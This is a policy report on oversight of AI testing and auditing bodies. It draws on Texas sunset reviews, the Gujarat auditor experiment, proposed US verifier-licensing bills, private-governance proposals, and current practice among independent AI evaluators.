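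The center's informal reporting to the White House makes auditing harder because the White House has no inspector general. If someone there phoned the center and told it to soften a report, the Commerce Department's auditors could interview the person who took the call but not the caller. GAO could ask the White House for records, but it would have the same trouble it already has getting them from the budget office.

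Congress could make an audit much more likely by requiring one. Eleven of the 23 projects in the Commerce inspector general's plan are required by law or special funding, and the office intends to keep doing mandatory work even after a large cut. If a bill such as H.R. 9363 required a yearly audit of the center's unpublished evaluations, the audit would no longer depend on whether a small office thought a $10 million program was worth its time. It would still depend on who was inspector general, so Congress could assign it to GAO instead.

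## Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews in Texas

Auditors usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A sunset clause sets a date on which an agency closes unless legislators vote to keep it, so they have to examine the agency even if nothing has. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976 and Texas the second in 1977. Another 34 states have followed, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*

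### The steps of a Texas review

The Texas legislature reviews agencies through the Sunset Advisory Commission. The lieutenant governor appoints five senators and one member of the public to it, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process.

1. A statute sets the date on which the agency will close, typically 12 years after its last renewal.
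2. About two years before that date, the agency submits an evaluation of its own performance and problems.
3. The Sunset Commission's staff study the agency, starting with whether Texas still needs it, and publish a report with recommendations.
4. The Sunset Commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. It votes at a later meeting on which recommendations to adopt.
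5. Legislators introduce a bill containing the adopted recommendations. They can change it like any other bill, and the governor can veto it.
6. If no bill to continue the agency becomes law, the agency closes, with up to a year to finish its business.

Staff keep the comments they receive before publishing their report confidential, so employees and companies can criticize an agency without being identified. Later comments generally go online under the commenter's name, so outsiders can see who lobbied for what.

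### The record since 1977

By September 2025 the Sunset Commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programs. Texas abolished 42 of them outright, or 7 percent, and merged 54 others or transferred their work. Most of the rest continued, often with changes. The 603 presumably include repeat reviews, since only 134 entities are on the current schedule.

Many of the first agencies abolished were tiny. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Report to the 66th Legislature* lists the Pink Bollworm Commission and the Stonewall Jackson Memorial Board among those abolished in 1979 and 1981. A larger agency, the Texas Lottery Commission, closed in September 2025 after reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions. The legislature did not pass its sunset bill and moved the lottery to another agency.

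The best Texas example of a review ending a regulator close to its industry is the Texas Residential Construction Commission. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that legislators created it in 2003 with homebuilders' backing and that consumer groups said it protected builders more than buyers. The Sunset Commission's staff concluded that the agency did more harm than good. Builder's *Texas Might Soon Be Looking for New Way to Resolve Defect Disputes* reports that the Sunset Commission itself voted against abolishing it in December 2008. But the agency needed a new law to continue, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Residential Construction Commission* records that the bill failed in 2009 and the agency closed. Without an expiry date, the agency would have survived the bill's failure.

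### Three reviews of the Railroad Commission

The Railroad Commission of Texas regulates oil and gas, and has had no authority over railroads since 2005. It is run by three commissioners elected statewide for six-year terms, who raise campaign money mostly from the industry they regulate. Oil and gas supplied 81 percent of Commissioner Christi Craddick's campaign money in 2012, according to an advocacy group's figure reported by Fort Worth Weekly. Another group, Texans for Public Justice, found that commissioners took $390,904 between late 2010 and 2016 from three entities with an interest in six gas rate cases, including $58,968 while the cases were pending. These figures show a conflict of interest, but not that a donation changed a decision.

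In the review before the 2011 session, Sunset staff proposed replacing the three elected commissioners with five appointed ones. The Sunset Commission preferred a single elected commissioner. The Senate agreed, the House wanted to keep three, and the bill failed. Legislators then passed a separate law that kept the agency going until 2013 and ordered another review.

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas* (2013), staff left the three seats alone the second time and concentrated on conflicts of interest. They recommended that commissioners:

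- raise campaign money only during an 18-month period around their own election, instead of throughout the six-year term;
- take no contributions from anyone with a contested case before them;
- resign if they ran for another office, except near the end of a term;
- adopt a recusal rule and explain in writing whenever they stepped aside from a decision.

Staff also wanted a new name, the Texas Energy Resources Commission, and independent judges for contested enforcement and gas utility cases.

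The railroad commissioners opposed the limits on campaign money, arguing that they should follow the same rules as other statewide officials. The industry was less united. The president of the Permian Basin Petroleum Association opposed the 18-month limit but supported the ban on contributions from parties to contested cases. Nobody filed a comment against the new name, but all 11 people who commented against independent judges represented energy companies or their trade associations.

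The Sunset Commission adopted the limits on contributions and the new name, but replaced the proposed recusal rule with an instruction to review the existing policy. It also replaced the proposal for independent judges with restrictions on private contact between commissioners and hearing examiners. The Senate passed the bill intact, but the House Energy Resources Committee never voted on it. A requirement to resign before running for another office passed in a different bill, but the governor vetoed it. Another short law extended the agency to 2017.

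By the third review, Sunset staff had stopped proposing limits on campaign money. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas* (2016) explained that legislators already knew about the issue, and that earlier proposals on campaign limits and the agency's structure were seen as a major cause of the two failed bills. The staff concentrated on enforcement instead. In fiscal 2015, inspectors found about 61,000 oil and gas violations, and the agency assessed $3.6 million in penalties, or about $59 per violation. The agency also issued about 9,500 orders to stop production, but staff doubted that it checked whether operators obeyed them. The bonds that operators post in case they go out of business covered only 15.9 percent of the cost of plugging abandoned wells.

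The Texas Oil and Gas Association did not ask legislators to close the Railroad Commission, but its president, Staples (2016), asked them to debate "controversial issues" such as the new name and independent hearings separately from the bill to continue it. That would have removed the reforms' main advantage, which was being part of a bill legislators had to pass. In November 2016 the Sunset Commission rejected the new name, higher bonding requirements and faster penalties for minor violations. The industry supported almost everything the Sunset Commission approved, according to the Texas Tribune's *Sunset panel passes on Railroad Commission name change* (2016).

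The law that finally passed in 2017 continued the agency for 12 years under its old name. The table follows the main proposals through all three reviews, and its 2017 outcomes come from the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2016–2017* (2017).

| Proposal | 2011 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Not enacted | Not enacted | Sunset Commission rejected it |
| Limits on campaign contributions | Not enacted | Not enacted | Staff did not propose them |
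| Independent judges for contested cases | Not enacted | Sunset Commission substituted a weaker rule, which also failed | Not enacted |
| Oil and gas regulation paid for mainly by industry fees | Enacted | Legislators raised the cap on the fund | Already in place |
| End the agency's promotion of propane | Not enacted | Not enacted | Enacted |
| Pipeline permit fee | Not among the main proposals | Not enacted | Enacted |
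| Plan to measure enforcement, and public counts of repeat violations | Not among the main proposals | Not among the main proposals | Adopted |

### What the reviews forced and what industry blocked

Because of the reviews, the Railroad Commission had to account for its work in ways it otherwise might not have. After the first review, the commission separated its hearing examiners from the lawyers who argued its cases. The new fees helped it increase its full-time oil and gas inspectors from 87 in 2010 to 97 in 2012. Ending propane promotion removed a small conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. The reviewers also published which proposals failed at each stage and who had opposed them, a record that most suspected cases of capture lack.

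But the changes that would have put distance between the commissioners and their donors all failed. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry's lobbying would count as deliberate. Showing that the lobbying caused the failures is harder, because the commissioners had their own reasons to protect their fundraising and the two chambers disagreed about how to structure the agency. Industry mainly used the reviews to stop new rules and does not appear to have taken any important power away from the agency.

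The threat to abolish the Railroad Commission was never believable. The agency issued more than 17,900 drilling permits in fiscal 2015, and the industry needed them as much as the state did. Legislators could always pass a short extension and drop the reforms, as they did in 2011 and 2013. The threat works better against an agency that its industry can do without. An AI testing body is closer to that kind of agency because developers in the United States and Britain can release models without its approval, so they would lose little if it closed. Legislators who wanted to keep it might therefore have to weaken it to get enough votes.

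The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that favors smaller government, sees the opposite danger. It argues that because a sunset bill must pass, special interests attach their own projects to it and enlarge the agency. It wants to repeal the provision that makes the bill compulsory.

### Evidence from other states

Texas keeps most of what it reviews, as is common among states with sunset laws. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. Legislators ended 104 of the boards or laws reviewed, about 21 percent, or about 11 percent without Ohio, which reviews many small committees.

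Baugus and Bose initially suspected that legislators use the threat of abolition to extract donations and support from regulated professions. They looked for states where this would be easy, where sunset committees were more partisan than the legislature and party leaders took part. Of the 25 states with enough information, only one met both conditions. They concluded that sunset laws chiefly help part-time legislatures control agencies that would otherwise drift toward the governor's preferences. Their evidence is indirect because they did not track donations around review dates. It also concerns what legislators want from industry, not how often industries use reviews to block reform.

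Research on the effects of sunset laws is mixed. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all 50 states and identifies sunset provisions as the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. A reduction is a success if the rules were protecting established firms from competition, but it could also be a sign of corrosive capture, and counting the rules does not show which.

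### Three devices with different defaults

People use "sunset" for several arrangements that have different results if legislators do nothing.

| Device | If legislators do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the agency | The agency closes | Texas agencies |
| Expiry of its powers | The agency remains but can no longer act | US rules on security at chemical plants |
| Compulsory review without expiry | Everything continues | A state that ended automatic expiry in 1992, listed in The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* |

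The chemical security rules show how much it can matter when an agency's powers expire. The Department of Homeland Security required high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists until July 2023, when Congress let the program's authority lapse. The department still exists, but it lost the power to inspect the plants or enforce their security plans.

A lapse in a federal agency's "authorization" usually has much less effect than a Texas sunset date, because the authorization is often only Congress's permission to spend money on the agency up to a certain year. The law that created the agency stays in force, and Congress can keep funding it. Funding authorization ran out in 1981 for the Federal Election Commission and in 2013 for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, but both kept operating. Such a date puts little pressure on anyone, since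 legislators can ignore it without consequence.

### Review and expiry clauses in AI laws

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies mainly on compulsory review. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must report by August 2, 2028, on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and it must report on the whole act by August 2029. Nothing expires if a report is late or critical. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be judging its own department. Texas reviewers work for the legislature, which gives them less reason to excuse an agency's failures.

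The act also gives the Commission the power, for five years from August 2024, to adjust certain technical provisions without a new law, including the amount of training compute above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Texas created an advisory AI council in 2025, but it is not among the 134 entities on the Sunset Commission's schedule, though the schedule's review criteria now include how each agency oversees its own use of AI. California's 2025 frontier AI law has no general expiry date, but from January 2027 the state's technology department must advise legislators every year on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Utah's 2024 law creating its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was due to expire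 in 2025, but legislators moved the date to July 2027.

H.R. 9363, the 2026 bill in Congress, would give the US center a legal basis that expires five years after enactment. The center would then lose its guaranteed place in White House discussions and its special hiring authority, but it could presumably continue to operate, since the Commerce Department ran it before without a statute. Renewal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so a president displeased by the center's findings could help end its legal protections by vetoing renewal, without dismissing anyone.

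### Whether fast-changing technology calls for fixed dates

Supporters of expiry dates argue that legislators writing AI rules know little about the models those rules will cover in five years. A threshold based on computing power, for example, stops being useful if developers learn to build equally capable models with less. A fixed date makes legislators return to the subject when they know more, which Gersen, a legal scholar who studied temporary legislation, counts among its main advantages. Bills with sunset provisions may also be more likely to pass, according to earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022).

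One objection to sunset clauses is that an expiry date favors whoever gains from delay. Opponents can end a law by stopping one chamber from voting on its renewal, and a company can lobby for that in private. In July 2011 a dispute in Congress let the FAA's authorization lapse for two weeks, along with the taxes on airline tickets. The agency furloughed about 4,000 employees, while most large airlines raised fares and kept the money that would have gone to the taxes. An AI developer that dislikes testing would also gain from a missed deadline, because it could release new models during the lapse.

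Frequent sunset reviews also strain agencies. Sunset staff acknowledged that three reviews in about six years were hard on the Railroad Commission's roughly 740 employees. A small AI testing body would have to take researchers off evaluations to prepare for each review.

Changing technology is a better reason to put dates on technical rules than on the office that applies them. A computing threshold can be out of date in two years, but the need to test models lasts longer. Legislators could therefore set dates for revising thresholds and definitions, keep the old version in force until they replace it, and make the testing body permanent. To avoid leaving outdated rules in place indefinitely, they could require a report from an outside reviewer every two or three years and a recorded vote on each recommendation. A committee could still reject a proposal that developers disliked, but it could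 not block the proposal by leaving it off the agenda, as the House Energy Resources Committee did in 2013.

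## Licensed private auditors and who pays them

A government testing body with a small staff could license private auditors and leave much of the checking to them. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please the companies they check. The strongest evidence on how much this matters and how to fix it comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

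Since 1996 Gujarat has made its dirtier plants hire certified private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The usual price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

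The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half of the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, four things changed:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated some of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20 percent, but not when one would happen.
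- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

Among plants that hired their own auditors, 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just under it. At the other plants, these false readings were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 percent. Some auditors audited plants in both groups at once and were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them, so the difference did not come from using more honest auditors.

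The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the board saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. The experiment does not show whether randomly assigning auditors would work if plants still paid them, or whether paying auditors from a common pool would work if plants still chose them. The old system does show that certification and a limit on consecutive years were not enough when plants both chose and paid their auditors.

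The result may not carry over fully to AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but honest experts can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Spot checks would work best on the parts of an AI audit that another team can repeat, such as a fixed set of hacking tests on a stored copy of the model. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results.

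### Licensed verifiers in the US bills

In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the US center would license private verifiers, and frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. In July the two representatives introduced this part of the draft, with some changes, as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

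The bill would give the licensing power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no fixed term. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier. Smaller developers that spend at least $1 billion would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, but the auditor would not need a license.

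A very large developer would choose its own verifier from the license holders. The bill does not explicitly state who pays, but the developer must "retain" the verifier and so presumably pays the fee. The clause on yearly audits forbids payment that depends on the result. For licensed verifiers, the under secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest. Even a strict ban on such payment would not stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different verifier next time.

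At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. These steps would not require the developer to adopt the fixes. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but it is unclear whether the developer or the verifier would have to take the corrective action.

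A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model by emergency order. The bill would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. These rules would have made an action like the June order against Anthropic harder, unless the government gave a different justification.

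The under secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or seriously departed from its approved plan. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored a sound recommendation. This gives verifiers a good reason to report faults, but only if someone later discovers the ones they miss.

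AI verifiers could still fear losing a client more than Gujarat's auditors did. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants, so a team with a full load lost about 7 percent of its work if one plant left. Probably only a handful of companies would count as very large developers. A verifier with only two clients, both of them very large developers, would lose half its business if one left. Each developer would have the same kind of power over its verifier that thrifts had over the Office of Thrift Supervision, because thrifts could switch to another regulator.

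The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a small verifier, and few firms might apply for a license. But the shield removes a threat that helps keep company auditors careful.

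Two provisions could reveal lenient verifiers. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" findings, and GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. But the extra assessments are optional, while the checks in Gujarat were routine and random. An under secretary could avoid bad news by never ordering one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight will begin too late without records made as events happen. Boeing's missing record of the door-plug repair shows how much an inspector can miss without them.

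The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23 with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it is still there. Trahan has been rewriting it. The version she summarized in November would let states keep stricter AI laws, which the original would have barred in areas such as outside audits. Its full text was not public by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Like H.R. 9363,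 the July version of the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 if Congress has not passed it.

### What happened in company accounts and credit ratings

Companies have long hired and paid the firms that audit their accounts. The best-known failure is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors under a board with the power to register, inspect and fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The European Union later required it for listed companies and banks, usually after ten years, but the company still chooses the next auditor.

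Credit ratings have the same problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. In one of two studies of the effect that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but would not easily explain one that grows with the business at stake.

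Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercial team that rated the deals. The agency therefore had the expertise to do better, so licensing only competent verifiers would not solve a problem like this.

These cases don't show that most paid auditors mislead the public. Company audits have survived partly because investors lose money when accounts are false, and they can sue. AI audits have no similar group to notice errors early, because a flawed safety report may do no visible harm for years.

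### The case for private governance

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most developed argument for relying on private overseers. He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers who voluntarily take part. Participating developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

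Ball mainly argues that a central regulator would itself attract capture. He agrees that AI companies could influence it, but worries more about industries that AI threatens. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies could press one office to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's work. He calls such an office a "legal chokepoint." He thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly, and that a technical agency would let them avoid the responsibility. He also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere assume that government must be the only provider of regulation.

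He argues on practical grounds that governments adopt new technology slowly and that Congress underfunds even agencies both parties support, such as the Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on chip exports. The US center's small budget also supports his view. The order that stopped its reports in June 2026 does too, because one instruction could not have silenced five private bodies that had their own funding.

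But Ball's design would still have a chokepoint, because someone must authorize the private bodies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a group that wanted to slow AI could lobby the under secretary to license only very strict verifiers, and a faction in power could threaten the license of a verifier that embarrassed it. Ball also thinks capture by technology companies is less likely because they have seldom lobbied for barriers against new rivals. Carpenter and Moss believe the more common aim of capture is now to weaken rules. Competing overseers would make that easier if developers could move to the most lenient one. Ball acknowledges this danger of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it.

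When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that campaigns for licensed verifiers and has praised the FRONTIER Act. He joined OpenAI in July 2026, more than a year after publishing the paper, so that job is a weak reason to discount its argument.

### Paying private regulators to be careful

Governments could also set a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators that compete to meet it. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed these "regulatory markets" in 2019. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study what would keep the private regulators careful.

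In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Investing reduces its profit by 1 unit per company but lets it catch many unsafe companies, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. Companies know whether their regulator has invested, and in the cases that matter most they behave safely only if it has. The table shows the outcome if the government adds a payment of 2 units, an invented figure.

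| Government payment | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for every company overseen | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 2 for every unsafe company caught | 0 − 1 = −1, because companies behave and there is nobody to catch | 0 |
| 2 for every company, unless the regulator missed something unsafe | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 if the government discovers the failure |

Only the last rule makes it profitable for a regulator to be careful. Bova and colleagues call it a "vigilant incentive" and warn that paying a bounty for each violation is an easy mistake to make. The rule works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed. If the government discovers a share q of the failures, a careless regulator expects to earn 2 × (1 − q), so being careful pays better only when q is above one half. Raising the payment from 2 to 4 lowers that threshold to one quarter, but Bova and colleagues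 find that generous payments lead to too much regulation where the risks are low.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licenses resembles a vigilant incentive, since a verifier keeps its license unless it misses a serious problem. Catastrophes are rare, though, so q could be close to zero without routine checks. The model is only a guide, because it has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the frontier industry, and it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies look for a lenient one.

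### The clearinghouse and state proposals

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal partly responds to *Trump v. Slaughter*. Since agencies can no longer count on independence from the president, they would oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves.

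Under this plan, a developer could not reward a lenient auditor because it would not choose its auditor. However, opt-in fees are a weakness because a developer unhappy with its audits could stop paying. A clearinghouse that feared losing its largest members might be slow to assign them strict auditors. Compulsory fees would remove that threat.

The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the president could probably dismiss its head. An official who controlled both the money and the assignments could send friendly auditors to favored companies. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would give the official less control over which auditor goes to which company.

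| Design | Who licenses auditors | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The state | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat during the experiment | The state | Random draw | A central pool | An independent agency, at random |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An under secretary of commerce | The developer | Presumably the developer | The under secretary, who may order a repeat assessment |
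| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse |
| Ball's private governance | The government | The developer, if it takes part | Private money | The government |
| Regulatory markets | The government | The AI company | The AI company, plus the government in Bova and colleagues' model | The government |

States have considered licensing too. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense in lawsuits. Like Ball's plan, it was voluntary. The FRONTIER Act bars states only from imposing new obligations, so it might allow a voluntary scheme, but the July version would block a state law requiring developers to hire a verifier.

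### How independent evaluators work today

For now, developers decide which outsiders examine their models and on what terms. The Federation of American Scientists writes that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on "company-selected vendors." Some evaluators sell their services to developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, relies mainly on donations. It has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has used free access to their models.

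A developer can still influence an auditor that refuses its payment. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had seen confidential information. METR said its other published reports had no such requirement. Because of the disclosure, readers could take the arrangement into account, but they could not see whether OpenAI had changed anything.

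A funder can also require an evaluator to keep the funding secret. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research institute, to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch had held some back to check. If Epoch had been required to disclose its funding, as the FRONTIER Act would require of licensed verifiers, readers would have known about the connection from the start.

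Developers can also end an evaluator's access. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that its model could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Developers can withhold models from government testers too, and Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. An evaluator with no contract or legal right to access has little recourse in these cases.

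The FRONTIER Act would change this for licensed verifiers. A very large developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The verifier would have to report any significant limits on its access. The outside firms that do the yearly audits would have a similar right without needing a license. But a group like METR would gain no right of access unless a developer hired it for one of these two jobs. If the government could assign each very large developer a second verifier, with the same access and a fee paid from a common pool, at least one outside evaluator would have a legal right to examine the models without being chosen by the developer.
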